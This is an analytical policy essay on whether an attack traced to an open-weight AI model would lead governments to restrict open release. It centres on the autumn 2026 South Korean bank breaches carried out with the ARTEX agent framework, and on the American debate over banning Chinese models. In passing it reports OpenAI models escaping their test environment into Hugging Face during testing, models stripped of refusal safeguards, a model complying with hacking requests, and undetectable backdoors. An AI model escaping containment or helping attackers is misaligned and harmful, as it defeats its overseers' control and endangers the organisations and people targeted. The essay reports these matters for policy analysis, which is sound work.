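# Would a disaster traced to an open-weight AI model mainly restrict open release?

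## Why an attack with a downloadable model poses a different regulatory problem

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters that result from training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. Some open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one of these, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and put its weights online eleven days later (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

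If attackers used an open-weight model to shut down a hospital network or a payment system, and investigators traced the attack to the model, governments would be under pressure to act. It is unclear whether they would mainly stop companies from publishing weights, the most obvious response, because they have at least five other options. The six options differ chiefly in who would have to act.

- A release restriction forbids the publication of weights or attaches conditions to it, and so binds the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on advanced open-weight models, contains a proposal of this kind: release in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment.
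- An export limit is a rule by which the country of origin controls the transfer of a model abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce drafted one in October 2026, as Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report. It would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure.
- A use restriction works from the receiving end: a country bars or discourages the use of a model on its own territory, or in its own government. In July 2026, according to reports that Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, discussed in a position paper, some American officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies.
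- A defender duty is a security obligation on the organisations that attackers go after. The nearest precedent is aviation. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, count the worldwide changes to aviation security among the results of the September 11 attacks, and much of that work fell to airports and airlines.
- A frontier-developer obligation is a duty, such as testing or audit, on every company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, open or closed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for one in the same position paper: mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release.
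- A misuse offence punishes the harmful act, or the supply of a tool made for it. In July 2026 two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider each received five and a half years in a British prison for breaching the network of Transport for London in 2024, a case that Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes.

Of these examples, only the aviation rules and the prison sentences are in force. The rest are proposals, a draft and a rumour, and none of them resulted from a disaster.

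These types of restriction also overlap. An export limit can in effect restrict release, because a file on a public website is available in every country at once, so a developer who may not export it can hardly publish it at all. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access.

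### What a developer loses by publishing

The developer of a closed model can shut it off after release. Khawam (2026) describes one such case in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Some six weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. From then on, no order to Moonshot from Washington or Beijing could have had a comparable effect, because other people already had copies of the weights.

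The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Anthropic found that someone had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. When someone runs a model on private hardware, the developer has no traffic to inspect and no account to suspend.

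Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards inside the model, chiefly its training to refuse dangerous requests. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, lists more than 8,000 entries under the usual term for models with these safeguards removed. In joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA describe the legal consequence, which is that safeguards a provider operates "are no longer universally enforceable."

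Hardly anyone disputes these facts, even among the companies that oppose restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, argues against prohibition but concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A ban on open release passed after the disaster would apply only to models that haven't been published yet. The model the attackers used would stay in circulation, along with versions that others have made by modifying its weights. The ban could prevent the release of the next, more capable model, but how much that helps depends on how fast models improve and whether developers in other countries keep publishing. Uren cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind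 the frontier. At that pace, the successors matter a good deal. For the model already in circulation, legislators are left mostly with duties on defenders and criminal offences for misuse.

An attack with a downloadable model poses a different regulatory problem mostly because many people who use an open-weight model never download it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, and Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* notes that both DeepSeek and outside providers sell access to it. These hosts can keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A government could impose duties on hosts within its jurisdiction long after the weights had spread. Khawam thinks export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. An attacker with enough hardware could run the model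 himself and avoid all these controls.

### Openness or capability

One prediction is that lawmakers would target open release. If the attackers ran a downloaded model, its public weights would distinguish it from the chatbots that voters and legislators use every day, and lawmakers could reasonably argue for treating it differently because release can't be undone. Companies that sell closed models also have a financial motive to support restrictions, since cheap open models undercut them. Uren repeats a claim that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, which came from a source whom the news site Axios described as close to the Trump administration.

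That claim comes from one anonymous source, and the public record gives reasons to doubt it. OpenAI and Google signed the letter against prohibition. Both also publish open-weight models, so their interest in a ban is mixed at best. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he pointed out that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition. Companies can lobby privately for policies they disown in public. Still, the commercial half of this prediction looks weaker to me than the half about visibility, which doesn't depend on lobbying.

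The rival prediction is that lawmakers would regulate capability in both open and closed models, because the same attack could come from a closed one. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face while being tested with their safeguards off. Amodei argues that a ban on use by American businesses would miss the attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He says testing before release would catch a dangerous model of any origin and could exempt less capable ones. From outside the industry, an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that they should still have the duties to reduce risk that closed models ought to have.

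Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. The proposal also raises suspicions of self-interest. Fortune (2026) reports that he has had to answer the charge that safety regulation leads to regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the established firms.

The two predictions are also harder to tell apart than they sound, because a law's effect on open release depends more on its conditions than on its title. A law that requires every frontier developer, open or closed, to show that it can detect misuse and cut off the user would in effect restrict open release, because no developer of an open-weight model could comply. If the law instead limited what a model can do with its safeguards removed, an open model could pass and a closed one could fail.

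The underlying disagreement is about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The letter's signatories say defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good example. Closed models' safety guardrails blocked the company's attempts to analyse the intrusion, so it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, over more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days. Amodei doubts that this generalises. He writes that in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building the defence would take years. Legislators could therefore respond differently to a disaster caused by a cyberattack than to one caused by a biological weapon.

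### What political science would lead one to expect

Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters affect legislation, and two of their ideas apply directly. In 1984, John Kingdon described policy as three largely independent streams: problems that compete for attention, solutions that specialists and advocates have already worked out, and politics, meaning the national mood, interest groups and the party balance. When the streams join, a window opens briefly, and people with a ready-made solution push it through. A disaster can open the window, but it doesn't determine what the resulting law says.

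Thomas Birkland described such disasters more precisely as potential focusing events. By his definition, as DeLeo and colleagues give it, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals that it could occur, concentrates that harm on a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most such events change the dominant issues on the agenda, and that interest groups then try to widen the issue or contain it.

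Attention to a disaster does not always lead to legislation, however. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland links to the accident's intangible effects and to a debate over nuclear power that was already highly polarised. DeLeo and colleagues add that opportunities for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience rather than single events, and that many laws passed after a disaster just send more money to existing programmes.

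On Birkland's account, the response to a disaster involving an open-weight model would depend on the kind of harm. Patient deaths or a city-wide blackout would resemble the Exxon Valdez, while a leak of customer records would be closer to Three Mile Island. Opponents of a ban have already organised, so a fight over whether the event was about open weights, Chinese technology or careless banks is likely to come before any fight over a bill. Timing would affect that first fight, because the public learns of the harm at once but learns of the model's part in it only after forensic work is done. After a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, the financial regulator issued its consumer alert on 6 October, a day before the security company CrowdStrike published its findings about the AI tools involved. With a longer gap, the public could come to see the event as a failure of bank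 security, which would give proposals for duties on defenders an early advantage.

Kingdon's account emphasises the policy solutions already available when a problem arises, and the United States had many before any disaster. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible for Chinese AI companies. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. These threats were a response to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes as an alleged theft of American research. A disaster involving a Chinese model would give officials a second reason for measures they already wanted, although putting a company on the Entity List would not delete existing copies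 of its weights. Those measures would make no sense if the model were American, and mandatory testing would be the most readily available response. If Kingdon is right, the model's country of origin would shape the response more than the technical details of the attack.

We can check this against real cases. A government that learns from an event should afterwards adopt a measure that fits the event's cause, while one that uses the event to pass a measure it already wanted will have proposed it earlier, for another reason. The date of the first proposal and the reasons officials gave for it therefore matter as much as the measure itself.

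### When is an attack "traced to" a model?

All of this assumes that investigators know which model the attackers used. Saying that an attack traces to an open-weight model also implies that the attackers ran the model from downloaded weights, not through a host, and that it affected the outcome.

The South Korean breaches show that one attack can involve models from several developers. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) is the original report. Investigators could identify the models because the attacker had been careless. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, he left directories open on his servers, and the configuration files and session histories in them pointed to the models he used. ARTEX, an agent framework (software that lets a language model run tools and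 carry out a task in many steps), relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the American Grok 4.6, and he asked Claude where to find buyers for stolen Korean data. Of these models, The Business Times' headline, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, named only Claude. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a similar mixture in a campaign against Asian governments, which paired a DeepSeek model with Anthropic's Claude Code.

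DeepSeek offers the weights of V4.1 Flash for download under the permissive MIT licence, so the attacker could have run his own copy, but he probably did not. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that he likely reached the model through a proxy or a reseller. The attack involved an open-weight model, but the evidence does not show that the model's openness played a part. Hosted use may leave records with a company, while a private copy leaves them only with the attacker, so investigators will tend to miss the attacks in which public weights mattered most.

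The hardest claim to establish is that the model made a difference, because it requires comparing the attack with what the attacker could have done using a closed model, an older open one or ordinary hacking tools. Policy analysts call the harm that a release adds beyond those alternatives its marginal risk. CrowdStrike's finding that AI tools can let a single actor carry out several intrusions in a short time applies to AI tools in general. ARTEX connects to ChatGPT and Claude as well as to DeepSeek, and nothing published about the case shows that the attack would have failed with another model.

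Different findings about the attack support different remedies. If the attacker used the model through a hosting service, the host could have noticed him and cut him off, so a duty on hosts would fit the case better than a ban on publishing. If another model would have worked as well, restricting one of them achieves little, but the case for defender duties and misuse offences still holds. Legislators don't have to wait for such findings, though, and may draft a bill on the basis of a headline linking the attack to a model.

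## The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026

In October 2026, South Korean legislators faced news that someone had used a Chinese hacking tool, running mainly on a Chinese open-weight model, to steal the data of tens of thousands of people from banks and other lenders. This is the closest real case to the imagined disaster, though it did far less harm. Nobody died, payments kept running, and the intruder apparently took no money from any account.

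Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest, discovered the first breach on 30 September. The intruder had bypassed the identity check on a service for loan agents. According to a Russian account, *Южная Корея приостановила смягчение банковской киберзащиты после атак с ИИ*, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates the sector, passed the intruder's internet addresses to other firms, and six more found that they had been breached too. The same address appeared at all seven firms, The Straits Times reports in *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*, so the authorities suspected a single attacker.

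By Sunday 4 October the seven firms had reported more than 67,000 victims in total, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. The first counts below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*, and some firms later revised theirs.

| Firm | Whose data | First count | Later count |
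|---|---|---|---|
| Yegaram Savings Bank | Customers | about 40,000 | 43,246 |
| Shinhan Bank | Customers | 25,727 | 25,729 |
| Welcome Savings Bank | Corporate customers and their contact staff | up to 2,200 | |
| Hyundai Capital | Mortgage loan agents | up to 146 | |
| KB Kookmin Bank | Customers and employees | 119 | 2,210 |
| Hana Bank | Customers | 89 | |
| BNK Busan Bank | Outsourced developers | 11 | |

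The stolen records included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. Regulators found no sign that the attacker had obtained passwords or card security codes, and he did not reach the internal networks that manage balances and transactions. The remaining danger is fraud. In an example from Korea JoongAng Daily, a caller cites a victim's real loan application, claims to have the bank's decision and asks for further verification. Changing a password does little to prevent this kind of fraud.

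*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that on 14 October the FSC counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records. Two weeks later the total was 20 firms, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026), and the brokerage Daishin Securities alone had lost the data of 38,490 customers. It is unclear whether one attacker was behind all the breaches, because the campaign that CrowdStrike described ran from late September to early October, while Daishin first noticed its intruder on 17 October.

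Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, also fell about 3 percent at the five largest lenders, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* also reports that fixed-term deposits, which had grown for five months, fell by more than 2.7 trillion won. The timing fits a loss of confidence, but these figures do not show that the breaches caused the fall. They combine all five lenders, including Woori and NH NongHyup, which had reported blocking the intruder without losing any data. Figures for each bank would be better evidence, because if frightened customers caused the fall, Shinhan should have lost a larger share of its deposits than Woori did.

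### ARTEX and the models behind it

ARTEX is an agent framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The user connects a language model to the framework, and SBS's *중국어로 지시했는데 한국 금융권 공격…어떻게 가능했나* compares the model to a brain and the security tools to hands and feet. The model studies the target and draws up a plan, the framework runs the tools, and the model reads the results and chooses the next step. Several agents can divide the planning and execution. Web services work much the same way in every country, and current models read Korean, so an attacker could give instructions in Chinese and still work on Korean systems.

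A Chinese security engineer who calls himself Autumn published ARTEX, an AI security tool, on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that ARTEX won a Chinese contest for attack and defence agents in September. The Korean breaches began within weeks.

It is harder to tell how much the tool added. The FSC stressed that ARTEX had not acted by itself and that a person had used it to search for and extract data. 최 (2026) similarly argues in *AI가 은행을 뚫었다?* that the AI created no new weaknesses but cut the time a human would have spent on searching and repetition. That speed matters for a bank with many outward-facing services, but a patient attacker with older tools might still have got in a month later.

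DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was the main model behind ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. Claude's part is therefore less clear than the headlines suggested, because a record of a Claude Code session does not by itself prove that Claude gave the answers.

In the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike called the attacker a likely Chinese speaker with a financial motive, expressed only "moderate confidence", and did not link him to any known group. In one session he had asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* reports that he had first entered a birth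 date that would make him 19. By the time that article appeared, Korean police had identified 28 internet addresses, most of which served to hide the attacker's traces.

### Downloaded weights or hosted access

In press accounts of its findings, CrowdStrike named the model used in the Korean breaches but not the computer it ran on, and nobody has publicly established that the attacker ran downloaded weights. The Paypers reported that he probably went through a proxy or a reseller, which suggests hosted access. Given the model's size, hosted access is also more plausible for one person with rented servers, but no public evidence confirms it.

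The case for a release restriction depends heavily on whether the attacker downloaded the model or used a hosted service. If China had forbidden DeepSeek to publish the weights of V4.1-Flash but had let it sell access, an attacker who used the hosted service could still have opened the same account, or paid an intermediary to forward his requests to DeepSeek, and ARTEX would have worked as before. A host that monitored its accounts could have cut him off whether or not the weights were public.

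Even then, a release restriction would have been of some use. Some resellers run their own copies of the public weights instead of forwarding requests to the developer. Without those copies, all traffic would have passed through DeepSeek, and one company could have seen it and cut it off. Public weights also weaken a duty on hosts, because an attacker who loses his account can move to a less careful host or set up his own copy. But these advantages depend on DeepSeek looking for attackers among its customers, and a restriction on publishing would not make it do so.

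If he did run his own copy, the argument for a restriction is much stronger. No host could have seen what he was doing, and only a decision before release could have kept him from getting this model, though he could still have connected a different one.

Investigators could settle the matter if a host or reseller kept records, or if the configuration files show where ARTEX sent its requests. Until they do, anyone who cites the Korean breaches as proof that open weights are dangerous is assuming that the breaches depended on open weights.

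### The withdrawal of ARTEX

ARTEX's developers voluntarily imposed something like a release restriction, but only after the banks had been breached. After the first news of the hacks, they added a ban on malicious use to the instructions. On 8 October Autumn announced on GitHub that "bad actors" had abused the tool and that he would stop updating it and release no further versions to the public. The page then disappeared, as SBS's *한국 금융권 해킹에 등장한 '아르텍스' 결국 공개 중단* reports, citing AFP and Reuters.

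Copies of ARTEX remained in circulation after it was withdrawn. Someone had already published a Korean edition. Its maker says it is meant to help defenders, and added rules for detecting traces of ARTEX. People also kept redistributing versions altered to evade detection, according to 세계일보's *중국어 지시로 韓 금융망 타격”…AI 해킹도구 소스 닫았지만 ‘변종 비상’*. The security experts it quotes expect the withdrawal to slow the release of new versions but see little chance that it will stop attacks with copies already in use. 박 (2026), in *누구나 내려받는 '침투테스트 AI'…악용 땐 공격무기 돌변*, found several other AI tools for penetration testing on GitHub, which an attacker without ARTEX could use instead.

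A framework is ordinary code and much smaller than a set of model weights, so it is easier to copy and change. Like weights, it cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it, so ARTEX's author could withhold only his next version. Daishin noticed its intruder nine days after the author's announcement, although nobody has publicly tied that attack to ARTEX.

### What the government did

The official response began on 4 October, three days before CrowdStrike named the models. President Lee Jae Myung ordered a thorough investigation and countermeasures. The FSC called an emergency meeting with industry leaders and told firms to block external access to their systems unless they could not operate without it. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial firms, warned roughly 500 of them about the attacker's addresses and gave them until 8 October to finish emergency security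 checks.

The FSC also paused a reform of South Korea's network-separation rules, which require financial firms to physically isolate their internal systems from the internet. It had begun to relax the rules in 2026 so that banks could use outside AI systems for defence. The first phase covered 49 large companies, and a second was to add 75 more. The FSC postponed the second phase one day before it was due to select those companies, until it had investigated the attacks.

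In a cabinet meeting that the government broadcast live on 6 October, the president said there were signs that the attackers had used AI models, and that people without special skills could now hack with ease. The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026) reports that he gave instructions to establish the facts quickly and to commit staff and resources to limiting the damage. He did not ask for action against any model or its developer.

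Two days later, a National Assembly committee approved a plan to summon the heads of five banks for a hearing on 19 October. The banks were KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, and the two that had repelled the attacker, Woori and NH NongHyup. The committee's secretary, Park Sang-hyuk of the ruling party, said members would question the bank heads about their responsibility for the lapses and seek specific commitments to invest more in security.

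At a hearing the same day, the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted that the government's own response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". He also said that officials were still considering easing network separation, because only AI could defend against attacks that use AI. They had discussed that change since June, so the breaches gave them a new argument for an existing plan, as one would expect from Kingdon's account. But the breaches had first delayed the plan, because they also showed the risk of connecting more bank systems to the outside.

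The emergency orders, by contrast, look like a direct response to the attack, because they closed the kind of entry point the intruder had used. Their effect is less certain. The checks found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms regulators had reviewed by 8 October, and the FSC announced plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable. However, the firms had largely inspected themselves, and most had rated their defences as adequate. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange* notes that the breaches at Daishin, the asset manager Mirae Asset and the crypto exchange Bithumb came to light only two weeks after regulators published those results.

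By 9 November the most concrete lasting change was an increase in the banks' security budgets. Shinhan planned to spend 115 billion won on information security in 2027, nearly 2.8 times its 2026 budget, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). Hana planned 100.1 billion won and Woori 76.3 billion. The banks made these decisions themselves under political pressure, and no new law required them.

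### Why the blame fell on the banks

Regulators criticised firms for weak authentication, for keeping too much data and for letting too many people reach it. The attacker had avoided the banks' well-guarded core systems and targeted the ones that employees, contractors and loan agents use. The banks were also slow to notice the intruder, with Shinhan taking more than 15 hours, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68.

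Two large banks, Woori and NongHyup, had turned the same attacker away, which also made it hard to blame the technology. His tools could be stopped, and the other banks had to explain why they had let him in. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacker may have tried harder at some banks than at others, but it was the closest thing anyone had to a controlled test, and it favoured those who blamed bank security.

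The banks replied, correctly, that the breaches had not compromised the financial system, since nobody had touched balances or transactions. But people's income and loan records had still been stolen.

Budget size alone does not explain which banks did badly. Shinhan had the smallest security budget of the four big commercial banks in 2026 and the largest breach among them, but KB Kookmin had the largest budget and took the longest to notice its intruder. Later figures show what may be one reason. KB Kookmin expected to spend only about 60 percent of its allocation for the year, and 17 of its 1,673 IT employees were dedicated security specialists. The FSC's chairman accordingly asked for a review of each firm's whole security framework, and bigger budgets for 2027 do not guarantee that such a review will happen.

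Jurisdiction had a similar effect. Of the parties involved, Korean officials could summon, inspect and fine only the banks, because the attacker was unidentified and probably abroad, DeepSeek and Zhipu are Chinese companies, and the engineer behind ARTEX is also Chinese. Only Beijing could have restricted the release or export of DeepSeek's models. Seoul could have barred Korean companies from using Chinese models, but that would not have hindered an intruder in another country.

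South Korean officials also put little emphasis on the Chinese connection. They treated the traces of ARTEX as evidence of the tool used, not of the attacker's nationality, and they were equally careful later in the month, when North Korean internet addresses appeared in large-scale scans of financial systems. According to TVN24's *Cyberataki na banki. Trop prowadzi do Chin*, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she did not know the details of the incident, but that China opposes hacking and rejects politically motivated disinformation. Because no culprit had been confirmed, Seoul had little basis for a diplomatic complaint.

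The main press accounts of the response up to 9 November contain no mention of a South Korean government proposal to restrict open-weight models, bar Chinese ones or put new duties on AI developers. They may omit a minor bill or ministry paper, and the government could still propose something later. The nearest thing to such a proposal came from outside government. In the newspaper column *AI is knocking on banks' doors*, Lee, a former president of the science university KAIST, asks developers and service providers to test dangerous uses before release and to react quickly to suspicious activity. Lee opposes blanket bans on open models because security researchers need the same technology to find and repair weaknesses.

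The Korean case therefore counts moderately against the prediction that lawmakers would target open release. Officials knew within days that the attacker had used an openly available tool, and within a week that its main model was also open-weight, yet they still focused their response on the banks. But the harm was a leak of records, which Birkland's work suggests is the kind of event least likely to force a new law. A government facing patient deaths or a long blackout might go beyond security checks and larger budgets.

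## Kimi K3 and the American debate over banning Chinese open-weight models

South Korean officials blamed the banks and, as far as press accounts show, did not restrict the models. In the United States, the news of October 2026 came during a long debate over Chinese models. Members of Congress and federal officials had been drafting ways to keep them off American computers since January 2025. No attack had prompted this work, which sped up twice, each time after a Chinese company released a cheap and capable model.

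### The proposals of 2025

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, linked the bill to DeepSeek, which it described as a data-harvesting, low-cost model that had made American technology stocks plummet. The bill would ban importing AI technology developed in China and exporting AI technology to China, starting 180 days after enactment. TechInformed interpreted the import ban as covering anyone who downloads a model such as DeepSeek R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

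Besides models, the ban would cover any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, which, read literally, might include a paper from a Chinese university. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage the technical lead it was meant to protect. The legislative tracker wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

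Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that executive branch officials had worked on four narrower measures a year earlier. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply chain powers against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory about the laboratories, and the White House considered an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

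This account rests on two anonymous sources, one of whom supplied everything except the supply-chain rules. However, members of Congress were publicly asking for action at the same time. Budd, Cassidy and Cornyn (2025) asked the Commerce Secretary in an August letter to investigate how applications built on DeepSeek R1 and other Chinese open models could harm Americans, and whether their developers had obtained restricted chips or broken American models' terms of use.

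### Why Kimi K3 revived them

Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave the losing side another chance. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what a website's visitors see) at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, put K3's price at about a third of its American rivals' and report that demand forced Moonshot to stop taking new customers within days. Meanwhile, some of the officials who had blocked the earlier drafts, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the government.

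Axios also mentions new fears about cybersecurity, but the best evidence about K3 gave them limited support. On 23 July, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). A weaker model can still help an attacker if it refuses nothing, and the safeguards on Chinese models have performed badly in tests. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from American government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

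In public, officials talked mostly about theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, and Bessent raised sanctions and the Entity List as possible penalties for such distillation. K3 gave them a prominent target, but the policy was already under way. In April, a memo from Kratsios had singled out China, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The same month, Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify the copiers and consider sanctions. Huizenga later tried to add his proposal to a larger bill through an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee as *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*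 (2026).

### What each instrument could do

The proposals differ in how close they come to stopping an American from downloading a model.

| Instrument | Who could impose it | Whom it would bind | Could it stop a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import ban, as in Hawley's bill | Congress | Everyone in the United States | It would forbid one, but enforcement would be hard |
| Entity List designation | Commerce Department | Anyone supplying the listed company with items under US export control | No |
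| Supply-chain rule | Commerce Department | American users or hosts of the covered technology | Possibly, but it could not recall existing copies |
| Host liability | President, by executive order | American companies that host Chinese models | No |
| Procurement ban | Congress, the White House or an agency | Agencies and their contractors | Only in government work |
| Official warning | Security agencies or financial regulators | Nobody | No |

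An Entity List designation has little effect on people who use the listed company's models, as the case of Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, shows. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, so nobody may supply it with American chips, software or technology without a licence. The designation does not restrict what Zhipu publishes. Just Security notes that Cursor and Windsurf, two large American coding platforms, still integrated Zhipu's models. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran one on its own systems to investigate its break-in.

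Axios' report that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license" therefore seems wrong as a description of the law. It may be right about cautious companies, whose lawyers might advise against any dealings with a listed firm. A customer could also break the rules by sending controlled technical data to a listed company. But a listing mainly affects the developer, which would have more trouble buying chips for its next model.

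A supply-chain rule would come much closer to a ban. The Commerce Department runs a programme for information and communications technology from foreign adversaries, and Just Security argues that the department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. There are two precedents. In June 2024 the department prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it prohibited a whole category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

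Neither precedent fits downloaded weights well. The department worried about Kaspersky because antivirus software has privileged access to a customer's machine. But an American company can run Chinese weights entirely on its own hardware, and Just Security concedes that no data then flows to China. The precedents fit better when customers use a model hosted on Moonshot's own servers.

A rule that named particular developers would also need to define a Chinese model. Companies adapt models and add their own data until, according to Tom's Hardware, it is unclear where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins. Cursor's coding agent, for example, derives from an earlier Kimi model. Unless the rule covered derivative models, companies could escape it with a modest amount of further training, but covering them would bring in a great deal of American software.

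Making hosts liable for Chinese models would probably have led most large hosts to drop them, though it appears milder than a ban. Under the order the White House considered, a company could host a Chinese model only if it guaranteed the model's security and accepted liability for any breach. No careful company could give that guarantee, because nobody knows how to prove that a model's weights contain no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Hosts currently promise very little. Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess the risk. The order would have moved that risk to the host.

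K3 is particularly exposed to such a measure. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few companies can run it themselves. Its licence also requires any model-hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use. A rule against dealing with Moonshot would therefore leave a large American host with no lawful way to offer K3, even though the weights are public. A smaller model under a permissive licence, such as DeepSeek's, is easier to run and requires no such agreement.

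Some procurement bans, like the listing of Zhipu, were already in force. According to an Axios newsletter, the Navy banned DeepSeek, and so did the Pentagon after it found employees using the chatbot on work computers. The concern was hosted access, since a chatbot sends what its users type to the company that runs it. The Pentagon could go further by declaring a company a supply-chain risk, which forces firms with government business to cut ties with it. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) points out that the Pentagon had not done this to DeepSeek as of March 2026, although it had blacklisted Anthropic in February in a dispute over military uses of Claude.

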